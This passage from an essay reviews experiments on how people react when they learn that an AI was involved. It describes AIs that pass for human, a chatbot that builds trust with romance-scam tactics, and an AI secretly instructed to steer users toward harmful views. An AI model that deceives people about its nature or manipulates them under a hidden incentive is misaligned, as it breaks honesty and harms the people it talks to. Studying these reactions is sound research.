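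Effort also doesn't easily explain why a human working with an AI is often rated no better than an AI alone. The physician who revised the AI's advice got no extra credit in the medical experiments, and the human author who used an AI got none in the experiments on stories. People who hear of any AI involvement may assume that the AI did nearly everything. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them, because readers assumed that the process was fully automated. If so, a deployer who discloses light AI assistance may be judged as if it had used AI heavily, unless it explains what the human did.

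### A label read beforehand

None of these penalties measures the effect of discovering a deception. The people who saw an AI label never believed that a human had written to them, so they had no deception to discover or resent. The people who wrongly believed the author was human gave their ratings before they learned the truth in the debrief.

Reports of this research can obscure the difference. USC Marshall, the business school where Yin and colleagues work, describes recipients as feeling less heard "when they learned a message came from AI", which suggests they changed their minds. But the experiment compared people who had read different labels. Someone who has already taken comfort from a reply might keep most of that comfort after learning that an AI wrote it, or might lose all of it and be angry as well. The difference between the labelled groups, a third of a standard deviation,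 doesn't show which would happen.

Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped with a reply they had been told was human. This was unplanned, but it was the closest any of these experiments came to people discovering an AI's involvement. The more participants suspected AI help, the less empathetic and supportive they found the reply. Suspicion may have made them rate the reply lower, or a reply that already felt hollow may have made them suspicious. Zhao looked for the same pattern and found no clear sign of it, though with far fewer people.

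## Experiments on when people find out, and from whom

Few experiments vary when people learn that an AI was involved, or who tells them. Those that do are closer to Ruth's case, but most measure sales or trust, and very few measure anger.

### Sales calls by a chatbot

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 real customers to receive a sales call from either a human or a chatbot. Some of the human callers were proficient and others inexperienced. In some calls the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation, in others it did so late, and in others it never did.

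When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by about 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. Those calls were much shorter, and customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

Late disclosure made the fall in purchases smaller, and so did a customer's earlier experience with AI. It would be easy to conclude that people mind less if they find out late, but sales figures can't show this. A customer who learns the truth late has already listened to the pitch as if it came from a person, so the news has less of the decision left to affect. Somebody can also complete a purchase and still feel cheated. For a company, late disclosure may look like a sensible compromise between honesty and revenue.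 For the customer, it arrives when it is least useful. (Article 50 now rules out this timing in the EU.)

The chatbot also predated modern language models by years, and it made highly structured calls to people who had probably seldom talked to a machine that could sell them anything. Another field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform had a voice chatbot call 11,000 drivers, and announcing the chatbot at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Drivers have more reason to listen to a dispatcher than customers have to listen to a salesman, and responding is a smaller commitment than buying. The 80% figure therefore reflects one kind of call at one time and is a poor guide to how people treat chatbots in general.

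### Owning up and being caught

Many people now encounter AI through someone else's use of it, such as in a colleague's report or a teacher's marking. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on trust in people who use AI. The experiments consistently found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it.

In a blog post, Glessmer (2025) describes a typical design. A teacher discloses using AI for grading, discloses using a human teaching assistant, or discloses nothing, and people then say how much they trust the teacher. The teaching assistant is a useful comparison because a teacher who admits to any help might look lazy. If trust falls further for the AI than for the assistant, getting help can't be the only reason for the drop.

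*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes experiments involving more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. If trust averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, for example, a 16% fall would take it to 4.2, which is noticeable but still above the middle of the scale.

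Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate also trusted its users less after disclosure, but the drop was smaller.

In these experiments, people judge a human who used AI, so the closest equivalent in Ruth's case would be a real nurse called Daniel who let a chatbot draft his letters. Ruth's complaint would then be about how he wrote to her. A general dislike of machines explains only part of such a complaint. Glessmer notes that people trusted a human who used AI even less than an AI that worked alone, which suggests they were also judging the human's conduct.

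Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, meaning the perception that an action is desirable, proper or appropriate in its setting. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), give the example of a human resources manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues might have several worries:

- Typicality: this isn't how people normally do the job.
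- Commitment: she is taking the easy way out.
- Authenticity: the shortlist may not reflect her own judgement.

They first analysed written interviews, in which people raised these concerns. They then ran and repeated an experiment with a short fictional scenario. Disclosing AI use made the person's conduct seem less typical, which went along with lower perceived commitment, then lower authenticity and finally lower trust.

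The experiment gives good evidence that disclosure lowers trust, but weaker evidence for that exact sequence. The researchers randomised disclosure but only measured the three perceptions, so people who had already lost trust in the manager might have rated her lower on all three. The thirteen earlier experiments tested legitimacy in several different ways, which makes the broad legitimacy explanation more convincing than the detailed sequence. Commitment also resembles the effort explanation for the label effect, for which the evidence is contradictory.

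If people object to AI because it is unusual at work, the penalty for disclosing its use should shrink as it becomes more common. About half of the 13,000 people in a global survey had used AI at work, according to the University of Arizona. Yet Ober reports that even people who used AI often trusted others less for disclosing it. Perhaps they know how little effort their own use involves, or perhaps norms change more slowly than habits. Reimann thinks the penalty may fade.

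The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with different disclosures about AI, and their trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. Yet around two thirds of them said they preferred detailed disclosures. With only 40 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust from a one-line label. The results also suggest that people may want information that lowers their trust, which is reasonable if they care more about judging a source correctly than about feeling comfortable with it.

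In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when someone else revealed a person's AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector, than when the person disclosed it themselves. Schilke told Ober that such exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

But when someone's AI use is exposed, people learn both that the person used AI and that they kept quiet about it. The extra loss of trust probably comes mostly from the silence, because companies lose trust in a similar way when no AI is involved. In three experiments reported in *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013), people received the same bad news about a company, either from the company itself or from a third party. They found the company more trustworthy, and chose it more readily, when it had disclosed the news itself.

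People would therefore probably react about as badly to discovering a hidden human sponsor. To test whether AI makes the reaction worse, researchers could expose one professor who had secretly given the marking to an AI and another who had secretly given it to a teaching assistant. Any extra loss of trust in the first professor would be due to the AI.

These results also leave AI users with an awkward incentive. Suppose that owning up costs 16 points of trust and exposure costs 24, where the second number is invented. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the average cost of silence is 24*p*, which is less than 16 whenever

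*p* < 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.67.

Somebody who cared only about being trusted would then do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above two thirds. The University of Arizona's article suggests that being upfront may be the better policy because exposure is so costly. Whether that's true for a self-interested user depends on how often people get caught, as well as on how angry others are when it happens. (There are better reasons for honesty than this calculation, such as the interests of the students.)

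### A week with a hidden AI

*The transparency dilemma* concerns people who used AI for their work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) is closer to Ruth's case, because its participants got to know an AI without knowing what it was, and the researchers told them afterwards. It is one of the few experiments on late disclosure in which people had time to form something like a friendship.

The 22 participants, mostly from a university community and its networks, thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, they texted with two partners, one human and one AI, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both partners followed a similar plan for winning trust, based on romance scammers' methods, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, both asked the participant to install a harmless app.

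Participants rated both partners before the debrief, and on average they trusted the AI more. The difference was significant for overall trust (*p* = 0.007), emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and felt connection (*p* = 0.020). The AI also scored higher for reliability and for trust in online conversation, but those gaps could more easily be due to chance.

People's behaviour matched their ratings. They sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and 46% installed the app for it, compared with 18% for the human. One participant described the AI as "almost addictive" company. These results show how much people trusted the AI before the reveal, but not how much of that trust they lost, because the researchers did not repeat the trust questions afterwards.

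The paper gives no figures on how surprised people were at the debrief or whether knowing about the AI would have changed their responses. The survey included no direct question about anger or betrayal, though people could write anything in the open comments.

In one of those comments, a participant wrote after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." They had enjoyed the conversations but at one point suspected an AI because the replies were so nice and caring. They asked their partner directly and believed his answer that he was typing between work projects.

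The comment sounds more like astonishment and loss than outrage. The participant does not call for anyone to be punished and still speaks warmly of the conversations. But the researchers chose to print this one comment, and 21 other people may have felt differently. The debrief may also have softened the reaction. Ruth, who had no debrief, might be angrier about the direct lie than about the software.

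After telling people that one partner was an AI, but before saying which, the researchers asked them to pick it out. Twenty of the 22 got it right. Guessing would produce about 11 correct answers, and the chance of getting at least 20 by luck is

(231 + 22 + 1) ÷ 2²² ≈ 0.00006,

or about 1 in 16,500. The numbers on top count the ways to get exactly 20, 21 and 22 answers right. So people had noticed something about the AI, even though they had trusted it all week.

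The researchers think hindsight bias is the most likely explanation. The AI had sometimes forgotten a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people had readily accepted an ordinary excuse. On this view, they later reinterpreted those oddities.

I think the change in the question explains more than bias does, because the answers were correct. During the week, a participant who noticed something odd had to decide whether a seemingly friendly person was a machine, which must have seemed unlikely. At the debrief, participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and only had to say which seemed more like one.

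People who say after a public scandal that the signs were obvious may be right about the signs, but they may still have had little chance of spotting the AI at the time.

The human partner in the experiment was a member of the research team who followed much the same plan to win people's trust, so participants had reason to resent both partners. But after the final reveal, the researchers asked only how people felt about the AI. If they had also asked about the human, comparing reactions to the two would have helped to separate anger at the machine from anger at the deception.

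### Learning what the AI was for

People who know they are talking to an AI can still discover something unwelcome about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates learning an AI's purpose from learning that it is an AI. Its 488 American participants knew they were asking an AI for advice, on subjects such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data, but they didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to steer them towards a harmful view.

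The researchers randomly chose 238 people to receive warnings during the conversation. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked its manipulative replies, and people could click to see the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 learned about the incentive only at the debrief.

Before the debrief, people who had seen warnings trusted the AI much less than people who hadn't. On seven-point scales, they rated it 3.51 versus 5.02 for good intentions, 2.89 versus 4.51 for sincerity and 2.81 versus 4.59 for ethics. With a gap in ethics ratings this large (*d* = 0.85), if one person were picked at random from each group, the unwarned person would give the higher rating about 73% of the time. The gap was smaller for capability, at 4.09 versus 5.09, so people objected more to the AI's motives than to its competence.

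The warnings also reduced how far people moved towards the harmful view. Those who saw them moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

At the debrief, all participants learned about the hidden incentive. They then rated the advice and AI assistants in general again, but not this particular AI. In the table, "before" means just before the debrief for ratings of the advice, and before the conversation for ratings of AI assistants in general.

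| Agreement, from 1 to 7 | No warnings: before → after | Warnings: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |
| AI assistants give useful advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| AI assistants have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
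| AI assistants are honest about their aims | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |

People who found out late changed their minds about the advice's accuracy by about one point, compared with 0.6 for people who had seen warnings. The late group still ended up thinking better of the advice, even though both groups now knew about the incentive. People may keep a favourable first impression even after learning something that undermines it. But the two groups had also had different conversations, because people who saw the warnings could argue with the AI. Those people had also repeatedly read that its replies were manipulative.

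The loss of trust in AI generally was smaller. Belief in the honesty of AI assistants fell by about half a point in both groups. Among people who found out late, the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind showed only a small, non-significant change. They may have seen this AI as a special case that researchers had rigged. Because everyone was debriefed, the experiment can't show how much trust people would have lost from a bad conversation alone.

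Participants rated whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong, the closest the study came to measuring moral outrage, but the researchers did not report the ratings. Participants' messages give some indication of it. Of the 1,927 messages from the group that received warnings, the researchers classified about 40% as offering no resistance and 28% as arguing with the substance of the advice. Fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives, for instance by asking "are you trying to manipulate me". Only 19 messages expressed discomfort and 13 were hostile.

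These shares slightly understate the reaction, because each person sent about three messages before the first warning. Without those 700 or so messages, hostile ones would still make up only about 1% of the total. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants were similarly calm. Their average agreement with "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" was 1.85 out of 7, although one group had read the chatbot's instructions to hide its aim.

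Hidden purposes may still make people angry. Expressing anger at software achieves little, and participants in a paid study can expect the conversation to end soon without much harm. The participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also had no company to blame, since the researchers had given the AI its incentive. The people who wanted stronger penalties in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did have a campaign to blame. Disapproval may therefore show up more clearly when researchers ask about the deployer than about the conversation.

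People might also forgive a hidden purpose that was good for them. In a related experiment, *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 British and American participants talk to AIs under several conditions. Some of the AIs had a harmful hidden incentive, and others had a benevolent one. With a lonely user, for example, a harmful AI might encourage dependence on itself, while a benevolent one would support the user's independence. The experiment could have tested whether people resented benevolent manipulation less than harmful manipulation, but participants rated their AI before the debrief, so the ratings can't show this.

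Neither experiment included a human adviser with the same secret incentive, so the results can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of the AI than of a person who had manipulated them for the same reason.

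## Experiments comparing anger at machines with anger at people

Several experiments have tested whether people forgive a machine more readily than a person by comparing reactions to the same wrong, such as biased hiring or a stingy offer of money, committed by each. There are plausible arguments for expecting people to forgive the machine either more or less readily.

People might be less angry at a machine because it has no malice. They usually want to know why somebody did wrong, and a cruel motive makes them angrier. If a hired actor had played Daniel, Ruth could imagine him laughing at her letters, which she can hardly imagine software doing.

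But people might be angrier at a machine because they lose more. If the other party had been an actor, Ruth would have been wrong about the nurse and the mother, but a person would still have read her news about her sister and might even have liked her. With an AI, she also loses the human relationship she believed in. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) gives two more reasons to expect extra anger. An algorithm can wrong thousands of people where one biased recruiter might wrong hundreds, and people tend to judge unusual conduct more harshly.

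Both arguments could be right if they apply to different targets. Ruth might feel little anger at Daniel but a lot at whoever set him up.

### Discrimination by a recruiter or an algorithm

Bigman and colleagues expected people to be less outraged at machines than at other people, and tested this in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Most of the studies used a story about a technology company that hires almost no women. In the main version, an external audit traces the problem to the first stage of screening, where women's applications get fewer stars than men's. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the stars, and others that a self-learning algorithm did.

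In the second study, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were by the discriminatory actions, from 0 to 100. The average was 73.4 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.42). This gap is the algorithmic outrage deficit. If one person who read about the human and one who read about the algorithm were picked at random, the first would be angrier about 62% of the time. Still, an average of 61 means the algorithm's bias provoked a lot of outrage.

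The researchers recruited most of these people after the first 240 produced a non-significant result, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely. But they found the same pattern in five more experiments, which also covered discrimination by race and age. The gaps ranged from 0.26 to 0.80, and the smallest came from a sample chosen to resemble the UK population.

Participants also rated how prejudiced the decision-maker was, for example whether it disliked women. The algorithm scored 15.3 points lower than the human. Among people who had read the same story, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points more outrage. The difference in perceived prejudice would therefore predict an outrage gap of

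15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13.0 points,

which is slightly more than the actual gap of 12.3. Perceived prejudice can therefore account statistically for the whole deficit. This doesn't prove that it caused the deficit, since people who were already angry may have rated the decision-maker as more prejudiced.

To test the cause more directly, the researchers gave some participants a reason to suspect the algorithm of prejudice. The 783 participants read about a biased human or a biased algorithm, and some also learned about the company that had programmed the algorithm. Both ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

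| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known as hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its programmers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known as friendly to women | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the programmers seemed sexist, people were as outraged by the algorithm as by the human. They may have thought the programmers had built their prejudice into the software, or they may have been angry at a company that underpaid women. Either way, outrage returned once there were people to be angry at. A hidden AI usually has such people behind it. For example, someone presumably decided that Daniel should pass for a nurse.

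When the machine itself seemed more human, however, participants thought it was more prejudiced (59.8 compared with 46.4 out of 100) but were no more outraged by it (51.8 compared with 52.1). Some had read that the algorithm formed tastes and opinions like a person on a hiring committee, and others that it was a calculating tool. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike machine seems more ill-intentioned but is also easier to trust and forgive, and that these effects cancelled out. Daniel was about as humanlike as software can be, but Ruth believed he was human, whereas these participants always knew they were reading about an algorithm.

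People's weaker outrage at programs doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI. In another of the studies, 155 employees of five Norwegian technology firms imagined that a biased person or program had controlled hiring at their own company. Outrage averaged 6.60 out of 7 for the person and 6.16 for the program. The gap was largest among employees who said they knew a lot about AI, and not significant among those who said they knew little. The sample was small and employees rated their own knowledge, so this finding needs replicating. The employees were about equally keen in both cases for the company to apologise, carry out an audit and try to hire more women.

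The deficit might also affect court cases. In the final study, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination under American law. They rated its liability at 66.6 out of 100 when a human had screened the applications, and 49.1 when an algorithm had. This gap (*d* = 0.61) is larger than the one for outrage in the second study. But the researchers had told participants that this kind of claim requires discriminatory intent, so anyone who thought an algorithm had no intentions was arguably applying the law correctly. They might have been stricter if the applicants had accused the company of carelessly using a system it hadn't checked.

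All these participants judged a wrong done to somebody else. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Among women the difference was smaller and just short of statistical significance, so victims may be less willing than bystanders to excuse a machine.

The wrong in the story was also discrimination rather than deception. The audit, a kind of third-party exposure, reveals a biased screening system. People can easily believe that an algorithm discriminated without anyone meaning it to, but it is harder to believe that nobody meant to deceive someone who received a month of letters from a nurse who doesn't exist.

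### Paying to punish an unfair offer

The ultimatum game tests whether people will give up money to act on their outrage, which they could otherwise express for free. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the proposer has $10 and offers $2, a responder who accepts gets $2 and the proposer keeps $8. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

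Refusing therefore costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people refuse offers of around 20% about half the time, often because they are angry.

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003), 19 people played as responders while in a brain scanner. Each played one round with each of ten people they had just met and ten rounds with a computer, and knew each time which it was. Everyone accepted the even splits, but they refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when the offers seemed to come from a human. Unfair human offers also produced more activity than unfair computer offers in the anterior insula, a brain region linked to anger and disgust.

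Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, measured anger more directly, by asking 51 people afterwards how angry each kind of offer had made them. Unfair offers from humans made them angrier than the same offers from a computer, and they refused more of the human offers. But the sweat response on their skin was similar for both.

The participants in this experiment believed that the computer had picked its offers at random, so it isn't surprising that they resented a mean person more than the computer. The result may not apply to a chatbot built to win someone's trust, because its behavior is much less random.

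Other experiments found gaps of very different sizes:

- In *Money talks* (2014), people refused 34% of offers from humans and 18% of offers from computers, counting fair and unfair offers together.
- In *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012), people refused 33.2% of unfair offers when the human proposer had chosen them, and 30.5% when a computer had taken over the choice.
- In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), where the offer also affected a third player with no say, people refused 48% of human offers and 47% of computer offers.

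In the 2012 experiment, people's decisions to refuse an offer depended much less on who had chosen it than on what else the proposer could have offered. They refused an 8–2 split 47.3% of the time when the alternative was an equal split, but only 18.6% when the alternative was even more unfair. They seem to have been judging how easily the proposer could have made a fairer offer.

Refusing a computer's offer can also be pointless, because if nobody receives the computer's $8, the responder gives up $2 without punishing anyone. Some players may have been just as annoyed with the computer as with a person but seen no reason to give up money to punish it. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

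A chatbot usually works for somebody, so experiments with a human beneficiary are more relevant to Ruth. In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played several economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for a real participant, who kept the winnings. The lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human. The difference is tiny, but it slightly reverses the older pattern and gives no sign that people were more tolerant of the machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) also cites an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused more unfair offers from an AI than from a human, and reported more negative emotions about the AI's offers.

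Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 British adults to rate how appropriate different ways of splitting £10 were, and paid them extra if their ratings matched the most common answer. The ratings therefore show what people thought others would approve of, which may differ from how they felt themselves. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving away £4 scored 0.21 lower when a person had handed the decision to a language model than when the person had made it. An equal split also scored 0.20 lower, so people can't have been objecting only to greed. They seem to disapprove of handing such a decision to a machine at all.

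This disapproval didn't make people much keener on punishment. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model than from a human. But they thought it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer, of 6 or more out of 10, if it came from the model. Anger at unfair treatment doesn't easily explain this difference, which may reflect unease about taking a machine's money on someone else's behalf.

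Nearly all this evidence comes from players who knew, before they decided, whether they faced a human or a machine. Dvorak and colleagues also included games in which players couldn't tell. These players behaved much like those who knew they faced a human, even though they expected people to hand many decisions to ChatGPT. The experiment can't show how they would have felt if they had learned afterwards which they had faced.

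The older experiments did deceive their players, but in a different way. Sanfey and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues fixed the "human" offers in advance, so a player who gave up $2 to punish a stingy stranger had punished nobody. Asking players how they felt on learning this would have been a small experiment on late disclosure, and a useful one because the players had started out angry at the supposed human.

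### An insurer that lies about its AI

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, studied how people react when they learn that a company's use of AI doesn't match what it said. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a company that said it used AI in its services, or from one that said it didn't. A few months later, the customer falls ill and the insurance covers less than they expected. The customer then learns whether the company used AI to calculate the cover.

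Participants rated how much they agreed with five statements, including "I felt betrayed" and "I felt lied to". The table shows the average betrayal rating on a seven-point scale.

| | The company used AI | The company did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had said that it used AI | 5.06 (honest) | 5.20 (false boast) |
| It had said that it did not | 5.51 (false denial) | 4.37 (honest) |

The false denial had the worst raw average, but the false boast and even the honest use of AI were close behind. Three of the four companies scored above 5. These averages alone might suggest that people feel betrayed whenever AI comes up, and that lying about it makes little difference.

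Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla instead compared each lie with an honest company that had made the same claim. Falsely denying AI use then added 1.14 points to the sense of betrayal (5.51 minus 4.37), a large effect (*d* = 0.85). Falsely claiming to use AI added only 0.14 (5.20 minus 5.06), which could easily be chance.

But the companies in each pair differ both in whether they lied and in whether they used AI, so the 1.14 points include any resentment of AI itself. Compared with honesty from a company that made the same use of AI, the false denial adds 0.45 points (5.51 minus 5.06) and the false boast adds 0.83 (5.20 minus 4.37), so the boast now looks worse.

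With either baseline, a lie added 0.64 points on average, and using AI to calculate the cover added 0.50. People in this experiment therefore minded the deception and the AI by similar amounts.

The right baseline depends on whose position you are considering. A customer who believed there was no AI and then learns that there was moves from 4.37 to 5.51, so 1.14 is the better measure of the effect of discovery. For a company that already uses AI and is deciding whether to admit it, the relevant figure is 0.45, which is how much more betrayed people felt when the company had denied using AI. Judging by the published standard deviations, this smaller difference is also unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.02).

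Every version of the story ended with a disappointing payout, so even the honest company without AI scored 4.37, above the middle of the scale. Customers who had received all the money they expected might have cared much less about how the company calculated it. The story also leaves out who revealed the truth, so it could describe either late disclosure or third-party exposure.

The experiment included no insurer that secretly passed its claims to human contractors, so it can't show whether people resent hidden AI more than other hidden arrangements. Nobody in the story talked to the AI or grew fond of it either, so the betrayal people reported was that of a customer rather than a friend.

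### How blame reaches the deployer

In their second study, Bigman and colleagues found an outrage deficit for the discriminatory actions. In their third, they asked 458 people about the company responsible for those actions. Participants first read only how the company screened applications and rated their outrage at its hiring practices. They then learned about the discrimination and rated their outrage again.

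| Outrage at the company, from 0 to 100 | Before learning of the discrimination | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used an algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |
| It used a human | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

The discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. But people already disliked the company more for using an algorithm, and its final score was not significantly different from that of the company with a biased human. Bigman and colleagues point out that asking people about the algorithm first may have reinforced their initial annoyance and kept the second rating high.

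A study of 211 other people did find a slightly milder reaction to a company that used an algorithm. Some of them compared two companies that had discriminated, and the one with the algorithm scored 54.4 on a combined measure of blame, punishment and anger, compared with 59.7 for the one with the human. The rest compared two companies that had favoured women, and gave the one with the algorithm less credit, at 41.9 compared with 50.8. So a company that hands a decision to software seems to get less credit for a good outcome while still taking most of the blame for a bad one.

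These results suggest that people look for a motive, find little of one in the software, and blame the humans behind it instead. Those humans might be the programmers, as in the study of sexist software companies, whoever receives the machine's earnings, as in Ozkes and colleagues' game, or the campaign behind a chatbot, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Niszczota and Antoniou add that people sometimes use machines to avoid blame for an unfair decision. Anyone who suspects a deployer of doing this has another reason to be angry with it.

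People who blame an AI's deployer sometimes blame the AI too. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) cites research in which people who thought an AI had done harm intentionally blamed both the AI and its developer. It also cites studies in which people blamed AI more than humans for similar behaviour, which seems to contradict the outrage deficit. Part of the explanation may be that people can hold a program responsible for a bad result, much as they might blame a faulty boiler, without being morally outraged by it.

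Banks interviewed 28 people about language models. When she asked for their general opinion of the models, half mentioned something bad, but many of their complaints were about developers, users or wider conditions. She then showed them invented conversations in which an AI misbehaved. In one, the AI revealed that it was using the person's chat history to make itself more profitable. In another, it made up absurd facts about Hawaii, including a species of flying dog. None of the conversations involved an AI that had passed for human.

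If blame does move in this way, whether Ruth would be less outraged by an AI than by an actor depends on whom the researcher asks about. In an invented example, she might rate her anger at 5 out of 7 for a hired actor and 5 for the company that paid him. With an AI, she might give 2 to Daniel and 6 to the company. A researcher who asked only about Daniel would find a large outrage deficit, while one who asked only about the company would find slightly more anger at the AI's company than at the actor's. None of these experiments deceived people with an AI or a human, revealed the truth, and then measured anger at both the interlocutor and the company.

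## Research on workers managed or assessed by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, assess or dismiss workers. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gives the example of a coffee shop where an algorithm predicts how many customers will come in and schedules the staff. One day it calls in a barista with a few hours' notice. Most research concerns software like this, which does only one part of a manager's job, unlike the AI that ran a shop in San Francisco.

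Nearly all the workers in this research knew about the software from the start, so the evidence is mostly about advance disclosure. The main exceptions are 69 debt collectors who received an AI's feedback under a manager's name, and some students who were told they had an AI supervisor that did not exist.

### Feedback on debt collectors' calls

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analyses a month-long experiment with 265 recently hired call-centre employees at a financial company in Asia, who phoned borrowers with overdue loans. Each made 100 calls a day. Either an AI or an experienced manager checked five of those calls, marked the mistakes and suggested better wording, and the employee received this feedback in a daily email.

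The company randomly chose who produced the feedback and, separately, whom the email named as its source. Some employees therefore received an AI's feedback attributed to a manager, and others received a manager's feedback attributed to an AI. The managers didn't know which label their feedback would carry, so they couldn't put in less effort when the AI would get the credit. The table shows how much the average employee collected per day, converted to US dollars.

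| | Email named an AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| An AI produced the feedback | $1,598 | $1,694 |
| A manager produced the feedback | $1,425 | $1,495 |

On average, employees collected 12.9% more with the AI's feedback than with a manager's. They collected 5.4% less when the email named an AI as the source, whether an AI or a manager had produced the feedback. A company that openly replaced its managers' feedback with an AI's would therefore gain about 7% ($1,598 compared with $1,495). That is a little over half of the roughly 13% it would gain by attributing the AI's feedback to a manager.

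The AI's feedback was more thorough, identifying about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, and suggesting more ways to correct each one. But employees learned less from it when they knew it came from an AI. Over the month, those who were told this corrected about 14 mistakes, while those who thought the feedback came from a manager corrected about 18.

In a survey afterwards, employees whose emails had said the feedback came from an AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues treat both reactions as a kind of bias, because the AI's feedback was better and the company was using it to train staff rather than replace them. But the worry about jobs seems reasonable, since the same paper cites a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were already considering replacing human agents with AI.

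The employees also responded to the quality of the feedback. Receiving the AI's feedback raised their trust in the feedback by 4.7 points on the survey's scale, while naming an AI as the source lowered it by only 0.8.

The loss from disclosure occurred mainly among employees who had been at the company for three months or less. Among longer-serving employees, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Tong and colleagues suggest that people with more connections in a company feel safer. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, and staff turnover was high, so the people who stayed may have differed in other ways.

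For a month, 69 employees received an AI's feedback under a manager's name, and they collected more than any other group. They might well have resented the deception had they learned of it, but the experiment measured how they worked while they still believed the feedback came from the manager. Another 66 employees received a human manager's feedback under an AI's name. Telling both groups the truth and asking how angry they were would have been a good test of whether people resent a hidden AI more than a hidden human, because the emails and the lie were otherwise so similar.

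Tong and colleagues suggest that companies could have human managers pass on an AI's feedback. This could work well if the managers say where the feedback comes from. If they don't, the company is hiding the AI again, and a third party could expose it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, participants trusted people less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

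### Decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal

Neither the AI nor the managers giving feedback at the call centre could promote or dismiss anyone. When software makes such decisions, people often think they are less fair than the same decisions made by a manager.

Lee had 228 Americans each read about one of four decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm. The worker and the decision were the same in both versions. The table shows how fair people thought the decision was, from 1 to 7.

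| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a maintenance job in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in a barista at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
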